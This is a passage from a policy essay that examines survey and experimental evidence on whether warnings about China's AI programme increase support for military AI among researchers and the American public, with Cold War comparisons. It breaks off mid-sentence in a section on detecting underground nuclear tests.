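Zhang and colleagues did not mention a foreign country's programme in any of their military questions, so a respondent who opposed autonomous weapons may have imagined a peaceful world or one in which China had already deployed them. The CSET survey's experiment varied the purpose of the contract and whether allies took part, but did not mention an enemy. RAND's scenarios varied the distance from the battlefield, the destructiveness of the action and the degree of human control, among other factors, according to a summary reposted in UNDEF's *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*.

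One item in the CSET survey comes closest to testing threat framing. Aiken and colleagues listed nine factors and asked which would make respondents more willing to work on a Defense Department contract. One was an increased threat to the United States from foreign adversaries. Of the people who already felt positive about such work, 40% (about 21 of 53) chose it, compared with 9% (about 3 of 33) of those who felt negative.

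If those answers are right, a warning about a rival mostly encourages people who were already willing. Limits on the work seem to appeal more to the unwilling, since 45% of those who felt negative said administrative or non-combat uses would make them more willing. However, respondents were predicting their own reaction to an unspecified danger. Someone who dismissed it when there was no crisis might answer differently during an invasion of Taiwan.

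The survey of conference authors asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage the risks of US–China competition over AI. On a scale from 0 to 3, the researchers gave it 1.77 on average, by far the lowest score of 13 issues, while the American public had given it 2.52. Researchers who feared China could still have given a low score. Zhang and colleagues note that respondents may have thought the risks were real but that companies and governments could do little about them. A researcher who wanted America to win might also have given a low score, because the question was about reducing the risks of competing.

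RAND's results suggest that plenty of engineers saw a foreign danger. ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* reports that more than 75% of each group surveyed considered Russia and China serious threats to the United States. A recruiter who told these engineers that China was a threat would mostly be telling them something they already believed. Nearly 90% of all respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies, ExecutiveGov reports, yet 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. They resemble the physicists of the 1980s who accepted that the Soviet Union was dangerous and still rejected space weapons.

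All three surveys ended before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the release of ChatGPT later that year, so they are a useful baseline but poor evidence of what researchers think in 2026.

### Contracts and commissions

On 13 June 2025 the US Army announced that four technology executives would join its reserve as lieutenant colonels. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief. The four would advise the army part-time in a new unit, Detachment 201. The army said it hoped their example would inspire other technology workers to serve without leaving their careers.

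Bosworth told The Wall Street Journal that there had been a lot of patriotism in Silicon Valley "under the covers" and it was now coming to light. If he was right, since 2018 people like him had become more comfortable saying that they wanted to help, rather than more afraid of China or more loyal to America. But four executives are weak evidence about researchers, and their current or former employers all stood to gain from closer ties with the Pentagon. OpenAI received a defence contract worth up to $200 million three days after the army's announcement.

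Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI received contracts with the same ceiling in July. In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which offers its three million staff commercial AI models. Bego lists Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok among the models, and notes that several of the AI companies had also joined Project Maven.

A researcher could therefore start contributing to military work without changing jobs or even hearing an appeal. By the end of 2025, someone who had improved Gemini's reasoning for students and programmers had also improved it for military officers. Even people who work on a particular project often don't know who is funding it. In the CSET survey, only 17% said they always knew.

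### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out publicly over the limits the company wanted on military uses of its models (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, *Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

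Amodei accepted that rival powers posed a threat. In a statement on 26 February, he wrote that he believed in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. He said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But he considered current models too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement, and he thought large-scale AI surveillance endangered the freedoms it was meant to protect.

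The Pentagon replied that it did not want to do either of these things. It argued that Congress and the courts should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. This is a serious argument, because a commander who relies on a company's software in a war needs to know the company will not withdraw it. Anthropic could answer that the law on AI surveillance was out of date, and that other suppliers do not have to sell products for uses they consider unsafe.

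After trying to persuade Anthropic, the government tried to force it to comply. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic went to court. Bego cites the stand-off as an example of how close ties with the military can endanger a company.

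In an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in. More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, later supported Anthropic's lawsuit.

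OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, and said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Katrina Mulligan, who led its national security partnerships, defended the agreement by arguing that running the models only in OpenAI's cloud would keep them out of weapons. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's work on robotics hardware, resigned. She wrote that AI had an important role in national security, but that the company had not thought long enough about surveillance and lethal autonomy.

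The people quoted in this dispute disagreed about what the armed forces should be allowed to do and who should decide. Almost none of them denied that the United States had dangerous rivals. The episode suggests that a government and the researchers it needs can clash even when both fear China. That fear may even have made the Pentagon less patient, since officials who believe they are in a race have a reason to treat a supplier's conditions as an unacceptable delay.

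### Recruitment in China

The Chinese state can select students for weapons work before they begin a career. In 2018 the Beijing Institute of Technology, which has close links with the arms industry, chose 31 school-leavers aged 18 or under from more than 5,000 applicants for a four-year programme on AI weapons. Each student was to have one mentor from the university and one from a defence company. The South China Morning Post, which reported the selection, quoted a professor who said that recruits needed "a passion for developing new weapons" and had to be patriots.

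One of the students told the newspaper that he had been interested in guns and weapons since childhood. That sounds more like the curiosity that kept scientists at Los Alamos than fear of the United States. But a teenager who had just entered the programme might be expected to tell a reporter this, and 31 students are a tiny fraction of China's engineers. The programme is evidence that the state wanted AI weapons specialists and could attract able applicants, but it doesn't establish why the students joined.

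American restrictions later let Chinese officials make a more specific appeal to researchers. In September 2020 Bai Chunli, then president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said the academy would turn the list of technologies America was using to choke China into a list of research tasks. He mentioned the lithography machines used to make advanced chips. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) quotes a later call by Xi Jinping for "complete self-reliance" and mastery of all core AI technologies.

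Bai's statement also invokes a threat. It had a factual basis, because Washington was cutting Chinese companies off from American technology. Scientists could easily check this, since a Chinese engineer who could no longer buy a machine did not need to trust a minister's account of American intentions. That may make the appeal more convincing than most American warnings about Chinese AI, although nobody has published a good measurement of how many people changed jobs because of it.

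China also uses compulsion. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Outsiders may mistake a researcher who stays in China under such pressure for one who has answered a patriotic call.

### The China Initiative and the scientists who left

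In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to fight economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. China had stolen American technology, and some defendants were guilty of serious crimes. But prosecutors also charged academics who were not accused of spying or theft. They accused many of these academics of failing to tell a university or a funding agency about a Chinese grant or post.

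MIT Technology Review examined 77 cases in December 2021. They involved 148 people, 88% of them of Chinese heritage. Forty of the 148 had pleaded guilty or been convicted. Some of the best-known prosecutions failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and the government dropped its charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2022.

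The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese espionage, in February 2022. By then, warnings about the threat of Chinese espionage had made some scientists afraid of their own government. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge of national security cases, said he had found no racial bias in the prosecutions. But he accepted that grouping cases under the name of one country had helped create a harmful impression that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

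In *Caught in the Crossfire*, published in the journal PNAS in 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues used the addresses on more than 200 million scientific papers to estimate how many scientists with Chinese names had left American institutions. They counted a departure when a scientist who had begun a career at an American institution started to publish only from a foreign one. They found 19,955 departures between 2010 and 2021, with the annual number rising from 900 to 2,621. A growing share of those who left went to China.

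Between December 2021 and March 2022, they also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. Yet 89% of the scientists surveyed said they wanted to contribute to America's leadership in science and technology. The investigations discouraged at least some of them from doing work that the government wanted done.

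The China Initiative does not account for the whole rise in departures. The annual number was already growing before 2018, partly because there were more Chinese scientists in the United States. Chinese universities were also offering better laboratories and salaries, and the pandemic disrupted careers everywhere after 2020. The survey may be biased, because the researchers carried it out with the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group that had campaigned against the initiative, and because frightened scientists had more reason to reply. Comparing Chinese scientists with Indian or Korean scientists in the same fields would help separate the effect of the investigations from the effects of pandemic rules and general hostility to immigrants, but not from the pull of Chinese job offers.

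The losses matter for AI because so many researchers in the United States come from China. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, estimated that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A warning about China can therefore drive researchers away from an American laboratory even if it persuades others to join. Nobody has calculated the net effect, which would depend on who left as well as how many.

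### Threat, pay, prestige or employer policy

Surveys make it doubtful that the contracts of 2025 came about because fear of China overcame researchers' objections. Most Silicon Valley engineers who answered RAND's survey in 2020–21 already saw China as a serious threat, but Google's pledge was still in force then, and that level of fear was not enough to bring the companies into military work. Greater fear of China after 2022 may have changed some engineers' minds, but no repeated survey shows how much it rose.

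Money is not a strong explanation either. A contract worth up to $200 million is small for companies whose industry spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, according to Bego. The companies may have been more interested in later contracts and the government's goodwill. Commercial laboratories already paid individual researchers far more than the Pentagon could. When Aiken and colleagues asked about the benefits of defence work, respondents most often chose interesting problems, followed by access to unusual resources.

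Bosworth's remark about hidden patriotism suggests that prestige mattered, because defence work had become respectable again. The CSET survey offers little support for this, since few respondents chose low prestige or their colleagues' disapproval as a drawback of defence work. But people do not always admit that they care what colleagues think, and a survey from 2020 cannot show how opinion at work changed by 2025.

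Employer policy probably explains most of the visible change. Once executives at OpenAI, Meta and Google rewrote their rules, thousands of people worked for military suppliers whether or not they had changed their minds. Warnings about rivals could still have contributed by convincing the executives, or by giving them an argument their staff would accept. In the CSET survey, researchers with experience of employers that did defence work were more positive about it. That might mean familiarity makes people more favourable, or just that sceptics avoid such employers.

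A good study would send AI specialists descriptions of a real defence post and randomly vary four things at once: the account of China's programme, the salary, the team's reputation, and the employer's rules on permitted uses and opting out. One true account of China could describe the drones in the 2025 parade, and another could stress how little outsiders know about their performance. To give the answers real consequences, the researchers could pass applicants' details to the employer.

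Two versions of each of the four features would give 16 descriptions. Half of the respondents would see each version of any one feature, so the same people could help answer all four questions. If 20% applied after reading the milder account of China, the study would need about 1,100 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. That means inviting about 13,000 people at the conference survey's 17% response rate, or 55,000 at CSET's 4%. Testing whether a warning works better when the employer also limits how the technology is used would take about four times as many people, for an effect of the same size.

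Historical data could help show whether researchers were responding to their employers' policies or to the perceived threat from China. OpenAI changed its rules in January 2024, Meta in November 2024 and Google in February 2025, while news about China reached all three companies at the same time. If researchers left, or moved into defence projects, soon after their own company's change but not after the others', policy would be the more likely cause. If researchers at all three moved at about the same time, after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the threat would look more important. Google changed its rules only two weeks after R1's release, so the comparison would have to rely mainly on the other two companies.

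## Does the framing change public opinion?

AI researchers mostly work on what their employers choose, but a government that wants a much larger military budget also needs voters to accept the cost. Cold War polls show that politicians and newspapers were sometimes far more alarmed than the people they claimed to speak for. That is a reason to check the claim, often made by supporters of such budgets, that the public is alarmed about a rival and wants action. For AI, two randomised experiments in the United States had conflicting results on whether a warning about a rival changes what people support.

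### Looking for the Sputnik panic

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, senators and newspapers described a country in shock. In *The Beginning of the Space Age and American Public Opinion* (1960), the social psychologist Donald Michael compared those descriptions with surveys from the time and found much less distress among ordinary Americans than public figures had reported. When Gallup polled people in Washington and Chicago soon after the launch, about half considered Sputnik a serious blow to American prestige, but most still expected the next great scientific advance to come from the United States. Two cities are not a national sample, though people in Washington were probably more worried than most Americans.

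The journalist Samuel Lubell, who interviewed voters that autumn, noticed that many of them repeated President Eisenhower's calming statements and did not seem to want more from him. This suggests that a trusted leader's framing can influence the public, though in this case the framing was reassuring. Eisenhower's approval rating fell between early 1957 and the spring of 1958, but the drop is poor evidence of alarm about Soviet science. Writers often blame Sputnik, but the fight over school desegregation in Little Rock and a recession came in the same period.

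University of Michigan surveys found that about half of Americans had heard nothing about satellites before Sputnik's launch, and nearly all had heard of them a few months later. A senator whose constituents kept mentioning Sputnik could easily have mistaken interest for fear. This evidence suggests that scientists, officials and legislators supplied much of the alarm behind the education act of 1958.

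### The missile gap and "Star Wars" in the polls

By early 1960 many Americans believed in the missile gap. In a Gallup poll that February, nearly half said the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, and about a third said the United States was. But in a Gallup poll on military spending at around the same time, only about one in five said the country was spending too little, while almost as many said too much and 45% said about the right amount. Even if everyone who wanted more spending believed in the gap, at least half of those who believed in it did not want spending to rise.

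Politicians still had reason to use the claim. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won the popular vote by about 0.2 percentage points. In an election that close, the missile gap could have decided the result by swaying very few voters, but so could many other issues.

Poll results on President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative depended heavily on how pollsters described it. *The Polls: ABM and Star Wars* (Graham and Kramer, 1986) collects four decades of poll questions about missile defence. Majorities usually liked the idea of a system that would protect them, and in the 1960s many people thought the country already had one. In 1985 ABC News and The Washington Post gave respondents the case for space weapons, followed by the objections that they would not work, would speed up the arms race and would cost many billions of dollars. About 41% then approved of the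 plans and 53% disapproved. The administration and its critics could therefore both cite polls in their favour. It is hard to tell from these polls how far fear of the Soviet Union drove support, because pollsters varied how they described the weapon but described the enemy in much the same way.

### A nationalist message that changed nothing

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ran the most direct test of the race narrative on the American public. In June 2018 the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults for them and told everyone that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. It then randomly divided people into four groups of about 500:

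- One group read nothing more.
- Another read a nationalist text, which said that America should invest much more to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo in which a senior National Security Council official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- A third group read about the risk of war. The text warned that both countries might rush to deploy weapons they could not control, and quoted Elon Musk on a third world war.
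- The last group read the same warning about uncontrolled weapons, but with a quotation from Stephen Hawking, who said that well-managed AI could be used "for the good of the world".

Everyone then gave their opinion on two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

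| Text | Agreed with more military investment | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Arms-race sentence only | 49% | 14% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% |

The war-risk text reduced support for military investment, which was the only statistically significant effect of either text. Agreement with cooperation was 49% in the group that read neither text, 46% after the nationalist text and 50% after the war-risk text.

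With the war-risk text, agreement with military investment fell by three percentage points and disagreement rose by six. Zhang and Dafoe write that the text lowered agreement "by 27%", which readers could easily take to mean 27 percentage points. The figure seems to describe the average score on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Calculated from the published answers, that average fell from about 0.61 to 0.45, or roughly 27% before rounding. This is about a sixth of a point on a scale that spans four points. Reporting it as a percentage is misleading because the same shift would be a much larger percentage if the starting average were closer to zero.

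Even the small effect needs replication. Three texts and two statements give six comparisons. If none of the texts had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance of at least one statistically significant result.

The failure of the nationalist text is also less conclusive than it looks. With groups of 500, a study will usually detect a change of about nine percentage points but often miss a smaller one. More importantly, the comparison group had also read that an arms race with China was beginning, and the statement about investment mentioned falling behind. The experiment therefore tested whether a stronger warning added anything to a mild one, and couldn't show how people would have answered if nobody had mentioned China.

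### If other countries build the weapons first

Earlier research had found that framing clearly affects support for autonomous weapons. In a 2013 survey of Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, a majority opposed such weapons, including most of the military personnel in her sample. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, then randomly varied the circumstances described to people. They were significantly more willing for the United States to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Support also rose when the weapons would protect American troops.

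In *How not to measure the public conscience*, Carpenter (2016) disputed that Horowitz's approach was a good way to measure whether the public finds the weapons morally acceptable. In his reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz called her survey path-breaking and said it had been his starting point. Both findings can be true, since people may dislike a weapon and still want it if an enemy has it. A campaigner for a ban would want to know what people think of the weapon itself, but Horowitz's comparison is more relevant for judging a threat framing.

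Horowitz's results may differ from those of the 2018 experiment because respondents faced different choices. His could match a particular weapon that others were building, whereas Zhang and Dafoe's had to decide about investment in military AI generally, and had already heard about China. Horowitz has sometimes described his finding more strongly than the evidence allows. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an account of a talk in the student newspaper the Colgate Maroon-News, quotes him as saying that once adversaries are developing the technology, people's moral qualms "go away", but an increase in average support does not mean that everyone's objections have disappeared.

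In 2025 Gallup asked a similar question together with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of the NSCAI. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 39% of Americans supported the development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons by the United States and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other nations developed the weapons first, 53% supported it and 32% opposed it.

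A change of 14 percentage points in support is large, but a follow-up question is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. The same people answered twice, and the second question differed from the first only by mentioning other nations. Respondents could tell which fact the pollster thought should matter, and some may have changed their answer because they assumed they were meant to. Others may have kept their first answer to seem consistent, so the poll could overstate or understate the effect. Gallup could have avoided these biases by randomly assigning half the sample to each version, so that nobody saw both.

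The follow-up was also hypothetical, and people who say they would support a weapon if others built it first may not believe an official who tells them that others are building it. In the same survey, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that a foreign government would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years. At least 35% of respondents must therefore have expected such an attack and still opposed the weapons when Gallup first asked.

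The Axios headline *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) mentions China, but Gallup's account does not. Respondents may well have thought of China, but they might also have thought of Russia or several countries at once.

### Wanting to lead, and believing that China is ahead

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), a survey of 2,000 people that spring, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10. When asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 72% again answered 6 or more, and 38% answered 10.

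RAND takes this as a "resounding yes" that the public regards AI as a contest America must win. The survey does not quite show that, because RAND did not ask what people would give up for the lead, and respondents could call leadership important without giving up anything. RAND itself notes that Americans made DeepSeek's chatbot the most downloaded app in January 2025, and that a third of adults use TikTok. Many people who would be concerned about Chinese leadership in AI evidently don't mind using a Chinese product.

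People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less concerned about China. RAND concludes that many Americans want to lead because they see opportunities in the technology, while their concern about China comes from their wider view of the country. This is reasonable, though other differences between people who know more and less about AI could explain the pattern. If RAND is right, a speech about a Chinese AI programme may appeal to an opinion about China that the audience formed long before, over trade or Taiwan.

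Many Americans also already accept the gap claim. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe asked half their sample to rate American AI research and the other half to rate China's. Forty-six percent rated the American work above average or best in the world, and 53% said the same of the Chinese work. In late June 2026 Pew Research Center asked Americans to compare the two countries directly (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Thirty-six percent thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% considered them about equal, and 33% were not sure.

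The best public estimates put the United States several months ahead in AI models, yet three times as many people chose China as chose the United States. The race narrative may have misled them, but so may news about robots and factories, where China leads in many ways. Either way, an official who says that America is losing is telling many people something they already believe, which could be another reason the nationalist text had no visible effect.

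### Fear of AI and support for military AI

Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked people to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from finding supply routes in satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous system got the lowest rating in every country, but its average was below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom.

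People who saw more benefits in AI were much more supportive of the military uses, and so were people with more hawkish views on war. People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive, although the researchers had predicted they would be less so. On seven-point scales, each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 of a point more support, compared with 0.45 for perceived benefits. Someone who gave the highest answers about risk would on average be 0.6 of a point more supportive than an otherwise similar person who gave the lowest.

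Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may want their own army to have it because they expect other countries to use it. If so, warnings about AI would increase support for weapons, which would help advocates of racing. But the questions about risk were about unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, the manipulation of voters and threats to humanity, and did not mention a rival. The researchers also suggest that some people simply regard AI as important, and so give high ratings to both its benefits and its risks.

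The pattern could also arise partly because some respondents tend to choose high numbers whatever the question. That would help explain why people with more confidence in international rules were also more supportive of military AI, a result that surprised the researchers. If fear of a lawless world were behind the support, confidence in the rules should have reduced it. Everyone answered the same questions, and only once, so the survey cannot separate these explanations.

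The results on particular rivals are also mixed. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI. Distrust of China made no clear difference in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan and the United States. A campaign that made Americans trust China less might not increase their support for military AI, though only an experiment could confirm that.

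*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, describes an experiment that did vary the enemy. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues gave people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China accounts of a conflict with either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The type of opponent made no significant difference to support for autonomous weapons. Information about the risk that the weapon would identify the wrong targets did affect support, in similar ways across the four countries. Everyone read about some enemy, so the study does not show that threats are irrelevant. It does suggest that ordinary people, like the physicists who judged "Star Wars", care whether a weapon would work.

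Fear may have more effect where the rival is close. For his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Public Opinion and National Security*, Singer (2024) used surveys and natural experiments in Britain, Taiwan and Israel. He argues that people become more willing to bear economic costs when their country faces technological competition from an adversary. In Taiwan, he studied the semiconductor industry, which many Taiwanese see as protection against a Chinese attack. He also found that Hamas's attacks made Israelis more hawkish even after Iron Dome had greatly reduced the physical danger. Unlike RAND, Singer measured willingness to pay. But Taiwanese and Israelis experience these threats directly, so his results may not apply to an American who hears about a laboratory in Beijing.

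### Speed against safety

People who read about the race might want their country to go faster, to be more careful, or both. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and asked them to choose between invented proposals for regulating AI, shown in pairs. Each proposal gave priority to either innovation or safety, not both, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level. The researchers combined these features at random so they could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

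People preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, choosing proposals that prioritised safety about 56% of the time and those that prioritised innovation about 44% of the time. The preference was about as strong for AI in warfare as for AI in workplaces and policing. The United States, whose government puts more emphasis on innovation, had one of the strongest preferences for safety. In China the result pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. Respondents with high incomes, good education and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. If legislators resemble that group, they may underestimate how much their voters want safety.

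Lundgren and Tallberg introduced the proposals with a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks, and none of the features they varied concerned a rival. Their respondents might have chosen differently if a safety rule had come with a warning that China would not follow it.

America's New Majority Project, a political polling group, tried something close to that. It asked Americans about AI policy, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and asked again. Afterwards 33% preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, which the group calls "a 14% increase". The share before the prompt was 19% if that means percentage points, or about 29% if it means a relative increase, which would make the effect less than a third as large. This was another follow-up question, so it has the same weakness as Gallup's. About two-thirds of respondents still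 did not choose the fastest option after hearing an argument designed to persuade them to.

Sponsored polls can also make worry look more decisive than it is. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,976 American adults for a technology policy think tank, found that majorities of both parties were "very concerned" about every possible use of AI it asked about. Such uniform answers give little idea of which concerns people would put first.

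Warnings about AI itself have not easily mobilised people either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children did best, and warnings about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. Several of these researchers work for organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation, so they had no obvious reason to make the extinction warnings look weak. They also found that people ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. When voters give an issue such low priority, politicians face little public pressure on it in either direction.

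### Why people can want to lead, regulate and cooperate at once

These findings don't contradict each other, because a country can test its own weapons carefully, spend more on them and negotiate limits with a rival, much as the United States did during the Cold War. Many people who hold all these views may therefore understand the policies perfectly well. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the correlation between support for military investment and support for cooperation with China was −0.05, so a person's answer to one question barely helped predict their answer to the other.

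Many people must want both American leadership in AI and rules on it. In Gallup's 2025 survey with the SCSP, about 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. If that figure and RAND's 72% for American leadership describe the same population, at least about 52% of Americans hold both views.

People may mean something different by "lead" than a general does. Someone who hopes AI will cure diseases can want American companies to be first and the government to test their products. Pollsters also usually ask about each goal separately, without saying what it would require giving up, so respondents have no reason to choose between them. In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, people who had read about the risk of war were somewhat more likely to treat investment and cooperation as alternatives (the correlation was −0.12), and the text they read had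 explained how one could damage the other.

The wish for cooperation is probably the least secure of the three. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in most countries preferred international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. Similarly, in 1982 about 70% of Americans supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, but far fewer did when pollsters added that the Soviet Union might cheat. Doubt that a rival will comply may therefore reduce public support for a treaty more than fear of the rival's weapons does.

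Even people who are hostile to China often want to keep doing business with it. American Compass, an advocacy group, reports that the respondents it classed as "China Hawks" preferred closer economic cooperation to further separation by 55% to 24%. This result is more believable because it was awkward for the group to publish, given that it discusses how the United States could successfully separate its economy from China's.

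### How long a message lasts, and what an opposing one does

Almost all the experiments on AI measured opinion within minutes, but research on other subjects suggests that much of the effect of a single message soon disappears. Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, found that one-sided articles about campaign finance changed readers' opinions at first, but the effect was gone ten days later. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that effects lasted longer. About half of the initial effect of an opinion article remained after ten days, and most of that was still there after a month. The effect of an article that gives reasons probably lasts longer than that of a slogan.

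A message's effect also depends on the opposing messages people hear. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman found that two equally strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out when people heard them together, while a strong argument usually beat a weak one. When they separated the messages by days or weeks in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), people tended to follow the most recent one. Druckman and Nelson also found that the effect of an article vanished when people discussed it with others who had read the opposite case. If these results hold for AI, a warning about China would change opinion most just before a vote in Congress, and least where opponents could reply immediately.

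An experiment with a single text can't settle how far years of repetition have moved opinion. Outside experiments, people hear the race narrative repeatedly, which could sustain an effect that might fade after one reading. The effect may not fade if events keep supplying new evidence of danger. But repetition could also mean that the narrative has already persuaded everyone it is going to persuade.

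Polls on the military budget show that even strong public alarm can pass quickly. In early 1980, after Iranian militants had taken American diplomats hostage and the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, about half of Gallup's respondents said the United States was spending too little on defence. By late 1982 only about one in six did, although Reagan was still warning about Soviet power. *The Public as Thermostat* (Wlezien, 1995) explains such reversals by arguing that voters ask for more spending when it seems too low and for less once the government has raised it. A recession and a growing deficit probably also contributed to the drop.

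### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would separate the facts about a rival from the call to act on them, and would give people a budget. Researchers could randomly assign American adults to five groups:

1. no text about a rival;
2. an accurate estimate of China's military AI, including what outsiders do not know;
3. the same estimate, with an official's call for more spending;
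4. a real but inflated public claim, with the same call;
5. the accurate estimate and the call, followed a week later by a reply that racing makes accidents more likely.

Each person would then divide a fixed sum of tax money among military AI, safety testing, ways to verify a treaty, and a tax cut. They would also say how dangerous they think China is and whether they trust the official. The researchers would ask again after two weeks and after three months.

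Comparing the second group with the first would show how much the facts alone affect support, and comparing the third with the second would show how much the call adds. The fourth group would show whether exaggeration sways people more than accurate information does. If support rose as much in the second group as in the third, officials could publish careful estimates without the rhetoric and lose no support.

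If half the people in one group supported a policy, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. They would need about 7,850 people across all five groups, or 11,200 at the start if three in ten dropped out before the last interview. Detecting a difference of three points would require nearly three times as many.

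Showing one group an inflated claim raises an ethical problem. The researchers would have to tell the group that the claim was exaggerated, but if they did so on the first day, they could not measure how long its effect lasted. They could follow the group for two weeks instead of three months, which would give a less complete answer but leave fewer people believing a false number for months.

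## What happened to safety research paid for by fear of a rival

The American government, like many voters, doubted that the Soviet Union would keep an arms agreement. From about 1960 it paid for a great deal of research in seismology, the study of earthquakes, to find out whether it could detect a secret nuclear test. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American senators and journalists, and fear of germ weapons then brought far more money into research on dangerous microbes.

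Both programmes aimed to protect people from a weapon. Seismologists developed a working tool for arms control and helped to explain how continents move. Biologists helped to produce vaccines and drugs, but their programme also gave many more people access to dangerous germs.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

According to the historian Barth in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, President Eisenhower refused in 1958 to open political talks on a nuclear test ban until scientists from both sides had agreed how to monitor one. A test in the air is fairly easy to detect because it scatters radioactive debris, but the only sign of a test deep underground may be a brief shaking of the ground, and thousands of earthquakes shake the ground just as hard every year.

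An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so every seismic station should record a push first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. A source tens of kilometres down must be an earthquake, because nobody can drill that deep. But when the event is small, background noise can hide the first movement, and a few scattered stations cannot determine the source's depth.

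Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 with recordings from only one underground explosion, an American test equal to 1,700 tons of TNT. They concluded that a monitoring system was feasible. That October the United States set off several more underground explosions, and American seismologists concluded from the recordings that small tests were much harder to identify than the experts had thought.

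Soviet and American scientists met again in late 1959 and disagreed about the instruments, the theory and the data. Their most important disagreement was about how strong a signal a test produces. Seismologists express the strength as a magnitude, M. Each side fitted a formula that predicts M from the yield of the explosion in kilotons, Y (the logarithm is to base 10):

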